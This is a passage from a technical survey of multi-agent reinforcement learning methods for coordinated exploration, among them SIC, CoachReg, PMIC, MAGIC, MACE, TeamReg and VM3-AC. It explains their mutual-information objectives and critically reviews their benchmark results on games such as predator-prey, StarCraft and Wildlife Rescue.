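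Drivers in the game of chicken have conflicting interests, but a team with a shared reward has a deterministic best joint policy, so a random signal cannot raise the team's maximum reward. The signal can still help the team try several plans without mixing them up, or stay unpredictable to an opponent.

### SIC: rewarding agents for following the signal

In signal instructed coordination (SIC), Chen and colleagues draw a random vector z from a fixed normal distribution at the start of each episode and give it to every agent as an extra input. They prove that if all agents observe the state, they can use such a signal to reproduce any joint policy that a central controller could follow. The proof assigns each joint action a set of signal values whose total probability equals the probability that the controller would choose that action. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium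 in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) uses the same device in theoretical work, defining a correlated policy by a single random draw that all players use throughout an episode.

Agents could also learn to treat z as noise and ignore it. SIC therefore trains a network U to reconstruct z from the state and the joint action, and adds a bonus for accurate reconstruction. The error gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the signal and the team's behaviour in that state,

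I(z;a|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s,z),

where a is the joint action. The bonus is higher when the team varies its joint action and when z settles which one it takes.

The bonus, which is the mutual information between z and the joint action, does not measure dependence between the agents. If z selects "both wheels left" and "both wheels right" equally often, the bonus is 1 bit, and so is the mutual information between the wheels. If z instead selects all four combinations equally often, the bonus rises to 2 bits, while the mutual information between the wheels falls to zero. The bonus therefore favours using every joint action, including the mismatches, and the task reward has to rule out the bad ones.

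In Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment, two teams of two play a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each agent chooses "access" or "yield", and the pair's combination determines the team's move. Both choosing access is a poor move, and the best strategy is to play each of the other three combinations a third of the time. Agents that choose independently cannot do this, because if each sometimes chooses access, both will sometimes choose it at once.

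After training with SIC, 5,000 sampled signals fell into three zones of roughly equal size, one for each good move. Using three moves gives 1.58 bits and using all four would give 2, so the agents gave up part of the bonus to play better. In a four-step version of the game, an independent team averaged a negative reward against a SIC team.

The evidence from predator-prey, where a team of predators tries to collide with a team of prey, is weaker. Chen and colleagues added SIC to MADDPG and compared the result with a version that kept the signal but dropped the bonus. The table gives the predators' scores against prey trained with MADDPG, with the reported spread in brackets.

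| Predators | Two against two | Four against four |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 3.07 (0.65) | 41.3 (3.9) |
| MADDPG with signal only | 3.14 (0.56) | 39.6 (6.6) |
| MADDPG with signal and bonus | 3.32 (0.47) | 42.2 (4.7) |

The full method beat the signal-only version in all eight pairings of prey type and team size, by 7% at most. Chen and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the differences are smaller than the spreads. The signal alone made little difference, which supports their worry that agents ignore it.

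*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) gives agents an arbitrary common signal, such as the time or date, and measures the signal's influence by the mutual information between the signal and an agent's action. The paper warns that the approach does not solve every problem, even in its own domain.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) links signals to plans without an information bonus. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded joint actions. The method groups these actions into distinct plans and gives each plan a region of the random noise, sized by how often the plan appears in the recordings. A central teacher network learns to turn noise from each region into the matching plan, and individual agents then learn to imitate the teacher.

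Agents with separate noise may still pick parts of different plans, or learn an average of several plans that matches none of them. Lee and colleagues therefore also test a version in which the agents share part of their noise when they act.

### CoachReg: choosing the plan from what each agent sees

In CoachReg, agents learn to recognise the situation and switch plans together, so they don't need a shared random number. Roy and colleagues divide the 128 units in the first hidden layer of each agent's policy network into four groups of 32. A *policy mask* turns on one group and turns off the rest, so each mask gives the agent a different sub-policy. At every time step, each agent uses its own observation to choose a mask.

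During training, an extra network called the coach sees all the agents' observations and proposes one mask for the team. Agent i maximises

Jᵢ = (expected return) − λ₁ E[ D( pᶜ(·|o) ‖ pᵢ(·|oᵢ) ) ] + λ₂ (expected return with the coach's mask),

where pᶜ gives the coach's probabilities for the masks, pᵢ gives the agent's, and o stands for all the observations. The weight λ₁ encourages the agent to choose the mask that the coach would choose, and λ₂ encourages it to act well when it uses that mask. The coach learns to propose masks that earn high returns and that the agents can predict. After training, the coach is no longer needed.

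The coach's second goal matters because the coach sees more than any agent does. Suppose only agent 2 can see whether a target is on the left or the right. If the coach picked one mask for left and another for right, agent 1 could only guess the mask, and its choice would diverge from the coach's by at least 1 bit on average. Training therefore pushes the coach towards masks that every agent can infer. Agent 2 can still respond to the target within its sub-policy, whereas TeamReg discourages such a response.

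Roy and colleagues used two measures to test whether agents switch masks together. The entropy of the mask choices measures how varied they are, and the *Hamming proximity* is the share of time steps on which two agents use the same mask. Both are needed because agents that never changed masks could still match perfectly. Two agents choosing independently and evenly among k masks would match on one step in k on average.

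Without the coach, the trained agents matched more often than that. In Spread, where three agents must cover three landmarks, their use of masks was almost as varied as if they had switched evenly among three masks. In Bounce, where two agents joined by a spring must bounce a ball towards a target, some teams chose a mask based on the target's position and kept it for the episode.

Chase, in which two agents pursue a prey, was the only one of the four tasks where CoachReg did not improve performance. Agents there tended to use a single mask and matched each other less closely. When Roy and colleagues kept the masks but removed the incentive to match, agents used more varied masks and were less synchronised. They still matched more often than if they had chosen independently, so some of the synchrony comes from the task itself.

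This synchrony differs from correlated exploration. The agents switch together because they observe the same situation, like drivers responding to a traffic light that is part of the state. Given their observations, each agent samples its mask and exploration noise independently, so the conditional mutual information between their actions is zero.

| | MAVEN | SIC | CoachReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the plan | z, chosen by a learned network | z, drawn from a fixed distribution | A mask that each agent chooses |
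| When | Start of the episode | Start of the episode | Every time step |
| What the extra objective measures | Information between z and the trajectory | Information between z and the joint action in a state | Agreement between the agents' masks and the coach's |
| Needed at execution | The same z for every agent | The same z for every agent | Only each agent's own observation |

### Acting in a fixed order

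Agents can also depend on one another without a signal or a bonus if they choose in turn. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the joint policy as

π(a|o) = Π πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

so that each agent conditions on its own observation and on the actions of the agents before it. They call this an *auto-regressive* policy. It differs from HASAC, which updates agents in sequence during training but has them act simultaneously.

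Fu and colleagues test policies on a permutation game in which n agents each choose one of n actions and earn a reward only if all their choices differ. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. Independent agents can learn one of these and repeat it, but cannot vary their choices without sometimes clashing. Agents acting in turn can choose evenly among all 24, which gives 4.58 bits of entropy with no failures. In the experiment, the auto-regressive policy found all 24, while independent learners settled on one.

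Agents may not learn to make their actions depend on one another even when their policy can represent that dependence. Fu and colleagues tested an auto-regressive policy in a game where two agents must cross a one-lane bridge in opposite directions. When they used separate objectives for the choices of the first agent, the first two agents, and so on, the policy learned to vary which agent waited, and its entropy at the bridge was 0.74. When they trained only the full joint policy, the entropy was 0.02, about the same as for independent agents.

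Acting in turn also requires a reliable channel that carries each action to the later agents before they choose. The agents learn more slowly, especially in large teams, and may come to rely on a particular order, so Fu and colleagues randomise the order during training. They recommend acting in turn for discovering varied behaviour, and agent-specific independent policies when only the final reward matters.

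Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) object in *Action-Graph Policies* that fixed orders treat agents asymmetrically and complicate decentralised execution. In their example, exactly two of five drones must climb. If every drone climbs independently with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.56% of the time. This limit applies only to identical policies, since drones with different policies could always send the same two up.

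Their alternative lets agents act simultaneously after computing a summary of how all the available actions fit together. It succeeded in 80–95% of attempts at standard coordination games, compared with 10–25% for other methods. The agents have to pool information about their observations before they act. Their choices are still independent given those observations, so the method improves coordination without correlating the agents' random variation.

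In *AgentMixer*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to limit the dependence to training. One network combines the agents' individual policies with the full state to produce a joint policy, and a constraint keeps the most likely joint action equal to the combination of the agents' own most likely actions. Each agent can then act alone after training. The table gives median win rates in per cent on SMACv2, a more random version of the StarCraft benchmark. ARMAPPO is Fu and colleagues' auto-regressive method, and MAT (multi-agent transformer) also generates actions in sequence.

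| Battle | MAPPO | MAVEN | ARMAPPO | MAT | AgentMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 55 | 68 |
| Terran, 5 vs 5 | 48 | 47 | 41 | 63 | 71 |
| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 48 | 66 |
| Protoss, 10 vs 10 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 47 |
| Terran, 10 vs 10 | 29 | 26 | 20 | 46 | 50 |
| Zerg, 10 vs 10 | 38 | 46 | 36 | 52 | 52 |

MAVEN beat MAPPO in only one of the six battles, and ARMAPPO beat it in none, so neither a shared plan nor acting in turn gave a general advantage over independent policies. MAT beat MAPPO in four, but Li and colleagues let MAT use more than local information during evaluation.

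## The case for rewarding dependence selectively

VM3-AC rewards agents whose simultaneous actions are predictable from one another. SIC rewards a team for following a shared signal, and basic social influence rewards an agent for changing what a teammate does. In all three, only the task reward separates useful dependence from harmful dependence. The last of the five views is that the bonus should help separate them, by being larger for dependence that leads to good outcomes.

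### Why mutual information cannot tell a good pairing from a bad one

The formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, so it takes no account of which action is which. Suppose the second agent's actions change places according to some one-to-one rule f. For instance, it goes right whenever it would have gone left, and left whenever it would have gone right. Each pair of actions (a₁,a₂) becomes (a₁,f(a₂)) and keeps its probability. The entropies therefore stay the same, and

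I(a₁;f(a₂)|s) = I(a₁;a₂|s).

Li and colleagues tested their method, PMIC, on a game named Wildlife Rescue, where the team's reward can range from 11 to −30 depending on which animals its two agents choose. It is the climbing game with one payoff changed and an extra option of catching nothing. Each agent goes to one of three animals, A, B or C. They earn 11 if both go to A, 7 if both go to B and 5 if both go to C. If they choose different animals, they lose 30 for A and B, earn nothing for A and C, and earn 6 for B and C.

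Suppose a shared signal sends the first agent to each animal equally often, and the second agent uses the same signal to follow a fixed rule. There are six one-to-one rules:

| Second agent's animal when the first goes to A, B, C | Mutual information (bits) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.58 | 7.7 |
| A, C, B | 1.58 | 7.7 |
| C, B, A | 1.58 | 2.3 |
| B, C, A | 1.58 | −8.0 |
| C, A, B | 1.58 | −8.0 |
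| B, A, C | 1.58 | −18.3 |
| Chosen independently | 0 | −2.8 |

All six rules earn the same bonus. Their payoffs average −2.8, the same as for independent agents. The two averages are equal for any payoff table, because the six rules together use every pair of actions equally often. Following an arbitrary rule therefore doesn't raise the payoff on average, and any gain comes from choosing the rule well.

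The bonus can also keep agents poorly coordinated. Suppose a task rewards two agents for matching, and each chooses left and right equally often. If they match with probability m, their mutual information is 1 bit when m is 0 or 1, and zero when m is 0.5. A pair that matches 20% of the time earns 0.28 bits, and would earn more by matching even less. Each extra percentage point of matching reduces the bonus by about 0.02 bits, so the gain in task reward has to outweigh that loss before the agents have an incentive to match more often.

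### PMIC: separating better episodes from worse ones

PMIC, short for progressive mutual information collaboration, raises mutual information on the team's better episodes and lowers it on the worse ones. It measures the mutual information between the state s and the joint action u:

I(s;u) = H(u) − H(u|s) = H(u) − H(uᵢ|s) − H(u₋ᵢ|uᵢ,s),

where uᵢ is the action of any one agent and u₋ᵢ stands for its teammates' actions. The measure has three parts:

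- H(u) is the variety of joint actions over the whole task. Raising it encourages the team to try different things.
- H(uᵢ|s) is agent i's uncertainty in a given state. Lowering it makes the agent's behaviour more definite.
- H(u₋ᵢ|uᵢ,s) is the uncertainty that remains about the teammates once the state and agent i's action are known. Lowering it ties their actions to agent i's.

PMIC needs no shared signal and uses one estimate for the whole team, whereas VM3-AC has to consider every pair of agents, or 276 pairs in a team of 24.

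However, I(s;u) does not measure correlated exploration. If two drivers both stop at red and go at green, and the colours are equally common, I(s;u) is one bit, although the mutual information between their actions given the colour is zero. In a game with a single state, I(s;u) is always zero. VM3-AC rewards agents for varying their actions together within a state, but this lowers I(s;u) unless the entropy of joint actions across all states rises as much as the entropy within them.

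I(s;u) also has the same limitation as other forms of mutual information, since swapping the names of the actions leaves it unchanged. PMIC's selectivity comes from its data, which it keeps in two buffers of past episodes. An episode enters the positive buffer if its return is higher than both the lowest return already there and the average of recent episodes. When that buffer is full, a new episode replaces the one with the lowest return. The standard for entry therefore rises as the team improves. Episodes that don't qualify go into the negative buffer, which discards its oldest entries first.

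Taken literally, this rule can discourage the best behaviour in games with only a few possible returns. Once the positive buffer contains only episodes that earned 11, a new episode that earns 11 does not beat the lowest entry, so it goes into the negative buffer. PMIC then both encourages and discourages the best behaviour, and the balance depends on the two weights.

Each buffer trains its own estimator. For the positive buffer, PMIC maximises a lower bound on I(s;u),

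E[ −sp(−T(s,u)) ] − E[ sp(T(s,u′)) ], where sp(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

Here u is the joint action the team took in state s, and u′ is a joint action drawn at random from other steps. The network T learns to give high scores to real pairs (s,u) and low scores to shuffled pairs (s,u′). The optimal T(s,u) is log( p(u|s)/p(u) ), which is high when the team takes that joint action much more often in that state than elsewhere. Neither term of the bound can be positive, so its value is a poor estimate of the mutual information, but PMIC uses it only to rank behaviour.

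For the negative buffer, PMIC minimises an upper bound,

E[ log q(u|s) ] − E[ log q(u′|s) ],

where the network q predicts the joint action from the state. This is a true upper bound if q is exact, but a learned q can break the guarantee. If the team's poor episodes usually end with both agents heading for C, q gives that joint action a high probability, and the agents pay a penalty for repeating it. The full reward at each step is

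rₜ + α × (lower bound) − β × (upper bound),

with both bounds evaluated at the current state and joint action.

### What PMIC's experiments found

In Wildlife Rescue, an agent that reaches an animal can hold it for eight steps while its partner arrives. Li and colleagues compared PMIC with VM3-AC, SIC and MADDPG over 1,000 episodes from each of ten runs. VM3-AC and SIC settled on the weaker pairs, B and C, more often than PMIC did. These pairs could also score higher than A on the measures of correlation that VM3-AC and SIC use. The result matches the relabelling argument, although Li and colleagues chose the game to bring out this weakness.

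Wildlife Rescue is also in Li and colleagues' wider benchmark, but the comparison there is unfair to VM3-AC. It caught no animals, and neither did the version of soft actor-critic without a predictability term. Li and colleagues traced the failure to double Q-learning, which uses the lower of two value estimates. Removing double Q-learning helped, while setting the entropy weight to zero did not, and adding double Q-learning to MADDPG made MADDPG much worse. Successful rescues are rare early in training and mismatches are penalized, so a cautious estimate can hide the rewards. The failure is therefore not evidence for or against rewarding predictability. For the direct comparison on the weaker pairs, Li and colleagues used a single estimate.

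Another experiment used predator-prey with 3, 6, 12 and 24 predators, again with ten runs per method. The prey followed a fixed policy, and the predators earned a reward of 10 for a capture. PMIC did best with every number of predators. With 24, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to hunt together, and VM3-AC took three times as long. SIC, MADDPG and the entropy-only learner all failed, so this result partly favours VM3-AC. VM3-AC is also slow to run. On a simulated robot with six agents, it took 183 seconds to run 1,000 steps, compared with 31 for PMIC and 24 for plain MADDPG.

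When Li and colleagues tuned SIC, the best weight on its bonus was 0.0001 or lower in seven of eight tasks, close to the bottom of a range that went up to 0.1. For VM3-AC, the best weight was usually 0.01 or 0.1, but the two bonuses have different scales, so the weights are not directly comparable.

Several further experiments test the parts of PMIC separately:

- **Steering.** Li and colleagues trained the positive estimator only on episodes in which both agents caught A, then used it to guide new agents, which quickly learned to catch A. After training on episodes in which both caught C, it led new agents to C. The estimator strengthens whatever behaviour it is given.
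- **Escape.** They took a policy that had settled on a poor pairing in Wildlife Rescue and switched on the penalty after 2 million steps. The reward then rose gradually above that of the policy without the penalty.
- **Both halves.** Using the bonus and the penalty together worked better than using either one alone. With a single mixed buffer, the estimators could not give useful guidance.
- **The estimator.** Replacing the lower-bound estimator with an ordinary one gave similar results, which suggests that the sorting of episodes matters more than the method of estimation.

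In tasks with sparse rewards, agents that maximised mutual information without sorting did worse than plain MADDPG, whichever form of mutual information they used. This is stronger evidence against indiscriminate bonuses than the comparisons with VM3-AC and SIC, because the learner and the estimator stayed the same.

Li and colleagues offer no theory of whether PMIC converges or finds the best policy. Its two weights strongly affect performance, and the chosen values for both ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1. Buffer sizes also affect performance. PMIC cannot encourage a good joint action before the team has found one. If every episode earns no reward, all of them go into the negative buffer, and the method can only push agents away from their recent behavior.

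### MAGIC: filtering influence by advantage

PMIC evaluates whole episodes, so it treats a blunder as part of a good episode if the team wins anyway. The method in *MAGIC* evaluates each step instead, and rewards influence on teammates rather than dependence on the state.

For each agent's action, MAGIC samples 64 alternatives. A learned model of the environment predicts the next three steps after the real action and after each alternative, with all the agents following their current policies from the second step on. MAGIC then measures how far the teammates' predicted futures differ. A one-step measure would miss delayed influence, such as when agent 1 steps out of a corridor and this changes nothing at first but puts agent 2 next to the prey two steps later.

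MAGIC then multiplies the result by a gate:

bonus for agent i = λ × κ × cᵢ, with κ = sigmoid(advantage), advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here cᵢ is the measured influence, scaled and capped at 5, λ is 0.05, and V is a critic that learns from the task reward alone. The advantage measures how much better the step turned out than the critic expected. MAGIC normalises it before applying the sigmoid, so an average step has a gate of 0.5. Steps two standard deviations above and below average have gates of 0.88 and 0.12. The gate reduces the bonus for harmful influence but never turns it into a penalty. All agents share the same gate, so an agent that obstructs one teammate can still receive a large bonus if another teammate scores at that moment. However, a version with a separate gate for each agent performed slightly worse.

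The table gives average win rates in per cent over five runs on six StarCraft battles. SCIC is an earlier method that rewards causal influence one step ahead.

| Battle | MAPPO | PMIC | SCIC | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 94.1 | 89.3 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| 5m vs 6m | 90.5 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| corridor | 54.8 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 83.4 |
| 6h vs 8z | 71.2 | 65.8 | 76.5 | 85.2 |
| MMM2 | 81.4 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 87.3 |
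| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| Average | 73.3 | 69.4 | 78.1 | 86.0 |

PMIC beat plain MAPPO on only one of the six battles. This may be partly because PMIC is sensitive to its weights and the comparison used recommended settings where they existed. In predator-prey, where PMIC had done well in Li and colleagues' experiments, it scored 44.6, compared with 34.1 for MADDPG and 57.6 for MAGIC.

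The baseline results here also call for some caution. MAPPO won 54.8% of its games in the corridor battle, but 97.5% in Liu and colleagues' comparison. That gap is larger than MAGIC's lead over MAPPO.

In the ablations, MAGIC kept more than half of its improvement over the plain learner without the gate that makes it selective. Averaged over three battles, MAPPO won 75.6%, MAGIC without the gate 84.4% and full MAGIC 88.8%. In predator-prey, MADDPG scored 34.1, MAGIC without the gate 47.3 and full MAGIC 57.6. Looking several steps ahead mattered more than the gate, since a gated version that looked only one step ahead won 82.5% of battles and scored 41.8 in predator-prey.

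MAGIC's look-ahead depends on the accuracy of its learned model. Win rates rose from 82.5% with one step of look-ahead to 88.8% with three, then fell to 74.7% with eight and 68.2% with ten. At ten steps, the model's predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from those with small ones, and MAGIC did worse than MAPPO.

The same work includes a proof that the best policy stays best if it beats every other policy by more than the largest total bonus, N × λ × 5/(1 − γ), where N is the number of agents. For the five-agent predator-prey task, that total is 25, which is large compared with MADDPG's score of 34.1. Stochastic policies can rarely meet the condition, since a policy that differs slightly from the best one gets almost as much reward.

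### Judging dependence by novelty

When rewards are sparse, PMIC and MAGIC have little basis for choosing which dependence to encourage. An alternative is to encourage dependence that leads a teammate somewhere new. MACE, the method in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, does this for agents that learn separately and send one another a single number at each training step, the novelty of what they have just observed.

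The paper illustrates the problem with ordinary mutual information using two situations. In each one, agent 1 has two actions, and agent 2 afterwards collects a total novelty of 1, 5 or 9:

| | Probability of 1, 5, 9 after the first action | Probability of 1, 5, 9 after the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Situation 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

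If agent 1 takes both actions equally often, its action carries 0.45 bits of information about agent 2's novelty in each situation. In situation 2, though, agent 1 can usually lead its partner to a novelty of 9, while in situation 1 its choice is mostly between 1 and 5. MACE therefore weights each outcome by its size:

E[ z log( p(a,z|o) / ( p(a|o) p(z|o) ) ) ],

where a is agent 1's action, o is its observation and z is agent 2's later novelty. The weighted measure is 1.3 in situation 1 and 3.1 in situation 2. At the end of each episode, when z is known, agent 1 receives

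z log( p(a|o,z) / π(a|o) )

for each action. The logarithm is near zero if the action has no connection with the novelty that followed, so an agent earns little for a teammate's lucky discovery. Each agent also receives the sum of the whole team's novelty.

MACE learned best in three grid worlds where agents must stand on switches to open doors for one another. In one of them, the weighted bonus was highest around the switch that let the partner into the next room. Replacing weighted mutual information with the ordinary kind made results worse in all three, and so did rewarding agents for z alone. In the cooking game Overcooked, however, the shared novelty bonus contributed more than the weighted one. In the grid worlds, a weight of 0.01 on the influence bonus worked much better than values ten times higher or lower.

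*MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, rewarding an agent when its teammates observe something new. Adding this bonus to a standard novelty method raised the best average reward in ten of fifteen mazes and lowered it in four, all among the smaller mazes. The researchers acknowledge that the bonus may hurt performance in hard tasks that need no collaboration.

### When agents should split up

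Novelty can also tell agents to stay apart. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent its own count of visits to each place, so that a place can be new to one agent and familiar to another. They then compare several ways to turn these counts into a bonus:

- *Independent* pays an agent for places that are new to it.
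- *Minimum* pays it only as much as the place is worth to the agent who knows it best, so an area that anyone has explored is worth little.
- *Covering* pays it for places that it knows less well than the average agent does.
- *Burrowing* pays it for places that it knows better than the average agent does, which keeps it working through one area until nothing new is left.
- *Leader-follower* gives one agent the burrowing bonus and the others the covering bonus, so that they follow behind it.

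Two agents searched a map for treasure. In one task they had to collect all the treasures between them, and in another they both had to collect the same one. The table shows the average number of treasures found, out of two, over six runs, in a grid world and in the 3D game VizDoom.

| Bonus | Grid, collect all | Grid, same treasure | VizDoom, collect all | VizDoom, same treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
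| Independent | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.52 |
| Minimum | 1.62 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| Covering | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Burrowing | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.94 | 0.63 |
| Leader-follower | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.61 | 1.93 |
| Learned choice | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.98 | 1.23 |

Burrowing, which spreads agents out, was the best fixed bonus when agents had to collect everything, and leader-follower was among the best when they had to meet. Each bonus did badly on the other's task. The last row shows Iqbal and Sha's method, which trains a set of policies for each bonus and learns which set earns the most task reward. The method draws one set for the whole team at the start of each episode, much as MAVEN draws a shared signal. It matched the best fixed bonus when agents had to split up, but fell short in VizDoom when they had to meet. Iqbal and Sha suggest that early commitment helps in such tasks, and the method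 delays it by trying every option.

A bonus for predictable actions can discourage agents from splitting up. A fixed division of the search receives no bonus, as with the two robots that each keep to one floor. If the division varies, the dependence between any two agents shrinks as the team grows. In Fu and colleagues' permutation game, four agents succeed only if they all choose different actions. If they pick one of the 24 successful combinations at random, knowing one agent's action rules out only one option for each teammate, so the mutual information between any two agents is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. If all four instead use a shared signal to pick the same action, it is 2 bits, and they fail every time. A bonus on pairs, like VM3-AC's, would therefore be nearly five times as large for the failing team. With ten agents and ten actions, the mutual information is 0.15 bits for splitting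 up and 3.3 bits for choosing the same action.

Separate searches also give agents different information, and TeamReg discourages them from acting on what their teammates cannot see.

The same tension runs through Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*. Their bonus compares an agent's current observation oᵢ with its previous one õᵢ, given what its teammates observe now:

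log p(oᵢ|o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ|o₋ᵢ).

By this definition, an agent earns more for moving to an observation that is likely given its teammates' observations, which favours regions where the team's observations are correlated. But the training procedure negates the difference, passes it through a function whose output is always positive, and caps the result at 5. Agents therefore receive a larger bonus for *unlikely* observations.

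The procedure's likelihood estimates also weaken the link to teammates. They count how many of the agent's own earlier observations lie close to its current observation and to its previous one, and teammates affect only the radius that defines "close". An agent that moves from a spot with eight close earlier observations to one with two receives a reward of about 1.5, while the reverse move gives about 0.3. In practice, the reward is mostly a bonus for leaving familiar places.

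Aydeniz and colleagues tested the new bonus in a simulated planetary survey in which up to six rovers had to observe the same target at once. With a single distant target, agents rewarded for individual novelty failed to reach it, while agents with the new bonus learned to reach it together over ten runs. In the survey, Aydeniz and colleagues also multiplied the bonus by the target's value when a rover came within range, which gave the agents a hint about the task. The new bonus still beat individual novelty in three games against an adversary, where the agents had no such hint. Combining the two bonuses helped most in the easier survey tasks and less when there was only one target.

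## What does the predictability term add?

PMIC and MAGIC try to reward useful dependence, which assumes that rewarding dependence helps at all. The results of TeamReg and VM3-AC leave room for doubt because each method changes several things at once. TeamReg gives each agent extra network outputs for learning about its teammates, and adds two more settings to tune. VM3-AC adds an entropy bonus, a predictor and a shared random input. Any of these could raise a score by itself, so the informative experiments remove one part and keep the rest.

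### TeamReg against teammate modelling

Roy and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget. For each method on each task, they drew 50 random settings and trained each with three seeds for 15,000 episodes. They then retrained the best setting with ten seeds for 30,000 episodes. The best of 50 noisy averages is usually high partly by luck, and retraining removes most of that luck from the final score.

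The comparison included partial versions of TeamReg and CoachReg. *Teammate modelling* is TeamReg with λ₂, the weight on being predictable, set to zero. *Unsynchronised masks* keeps CoachReg's choice between sub-policies but removes the coach. The comparison also had two simpler baselines: DDPG, in which each agent's critic sees only that agent's information, and a version of MADDPG in which all agents share one set of networks.

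In Spread, the team earns a point per step for each landmark it covers and loses one for each collision. In Bounce, the agents earn 10 if the ball bounces towards the target and at most 0.2 otherwise, so a score of 4 means they hit the target in roughly 40% of episodes. In Chase, they earn a point per step for each predator touching the prey. The table gives average returns, with standard errors in brackets. The next section discusses a fourth task, Compromise, which has a competitive element.

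| Method | Spread | Bounce | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 133 (12) | 3.6 (1.4) | 727 (87) |
| MADDPG | 159 (6) | 4.0 (1.6) | 834 (80) |
| MADDPG, shared networks | 47 (8) | 0.0 (0.0) | 980 (64) |
| Teammate modelling | 183 (10) | 3.8 (1.5) | 946 (69) |
| TeamReg | 216 (12) | 5.8 (1.3) | 917 (90) |
| Unsynchronised masks | 221 (11) | 3.7 (1.1) | 722 (82) |
| CoachReg | 210 (12) | 7.4 (1.2) | 949 (54) |

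The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A difference smaller than about twice this standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Difference | Spread | Bounce | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamReg − MADDPG | +57 (13) | +1.8 (2.1) | +83 (120) |
| Teammate modelling − MADDPG | +24 (12) | −0.2 (2.2) | +112 (106) |
| TeamReg − teammate modelling | +33 (16) | +2.0 (2.0) | −29 (113) |
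| Unsynchronised masks − MADDPG | +62 (13) | −0.3 (1.9) | −112 (115) |
| CoachReg − unsynchronised masks | −11 (16) | +3.7 (1.6) | +227 (98) |

TeamReg clearly beats MADDPG on Spread, but the evidence that the reward for being predictable helps is thin. Comparing TeamReg with teammate modelling isolates that reward, and on Spread the gap between them is just over two standard errors, which is weak when the table contains fifteen comparisons. Roy and colleagues count Bounce among TeamReg's significant improvements, but the gap there is no larger than its standard error. They also write that TeamReg beat teammate modelling on every task except Compromise, but teammate modelling scored slightly higher on Chase.

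The best settings found in the search also suggest that the predictability term adds little on Bounce and Chase. On Bounce, the best settings for TeamReg and for teammate modelling were identical apart from the term's weight, λ₂, which was 0.0026 for TeamReg. That is close to switching the term off, since the search range ran from 0.001 to 1, so the difference between 3.8 and 5.8 is probably mostly chance. The best weight on Chase was also 0.0026. Of the three tasks in the table, only Spread had a substantial best weight, 0.29, and only there may the term have helped.

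On Spread, agents with unsynchronised masks gained as much over MADDPG as agents trained with either full method, although they had no incentive to match or predict one another. A gain of about 60 points on this task is therefore not evidence of coordination, and the coach added nothing. Roy and colleagues suggest that masks suit Spread because the task amounts to picking one landmark from a set. The masks may also improve exploration, since switching sub-policy changes an agent's behaviour more than adding a little noise to its action does.

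The evidence for CoachReg's incentive to synchronise is stronger than the evidence for TeamReg's incentive to be predictable. CoachReg beat unsynchronised masks by more than two standard errors on both Bounce and Chase. On Chase, however, the unsynchronised masks had lowered the score, and the coach mainly restored it.

Roy and colleagues also measured prediction error directly on Spread. It was highest for MADDPG, lower with teammate modelling and lowest with TeamReg, so λ₂ does make agents more predictable. The error rose again after about 8,000 episodes, when the agents began to master the task. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the task reward having grown strong enough to outweigh the extra objective. The rise fits their idea that predictability guides agents before rewards arrive, but it also fits the worry that doing the task well requires agents to act on information their teammates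 lack.

Having more hyperparameters to tune does not seem to explain the gains. Across the 50 random configurations, TeamReg and CoachReg raised the upper quartile of scores, so more configurations worked well. The partial versions raised it too, which suggests that the added outputs and masks make training less sensitive to hyperparameters, with or without a reward for dependence between agents.

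In a football task, three attackers had to score against a defender and a goalkeeper that followed fixed rules. Each attacker chose among 21 actions. Roy and colleagues drew 25 settings per method and retrained the best one with ten seeds for 80,000 episodes. MADDPG earned an average return of 0.004 (standard error 0.002), TeamReg 0.006 (0.003) and CoachReg 0.088, so TeamReg made no detectable difference. CoachReg's lead is nearly five standard errors, but its agents still scored in fewer than one episode in ten if a goal counts as 1. The comparison did not include unsynchronised masks, so it doesn't show whether the coach or the masks produced the lead.

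### VM3-AC's benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested VM3-AC on eight versions of four continuous-control tasks, with seven seeds each:

- *Multi-walker*: two-legged robots carry a large package together, and an episode ends if one falls or they drop it.
- *Predator-prey*: two, three or four predators hunt 16 prey. In the version with four, two predators must catch a prey at the same moment.
- *Cooperative treasure collection*: some agents gather treasures and hand them to agents acting as banks of the matching colour.
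- *Cooperative navigation*: three agents cover three landmarks without colliding.

The baselines were MADDPG, MAVEN, social influence with a model of other agents, and MA-AC, which is VM3-AC without the bonus or the shared signal. VM3-AC had the best learning curves throughout. Its lead was largest in multi-walker and in the hunt with four predators, the tasks that most need simultaneous coordination.

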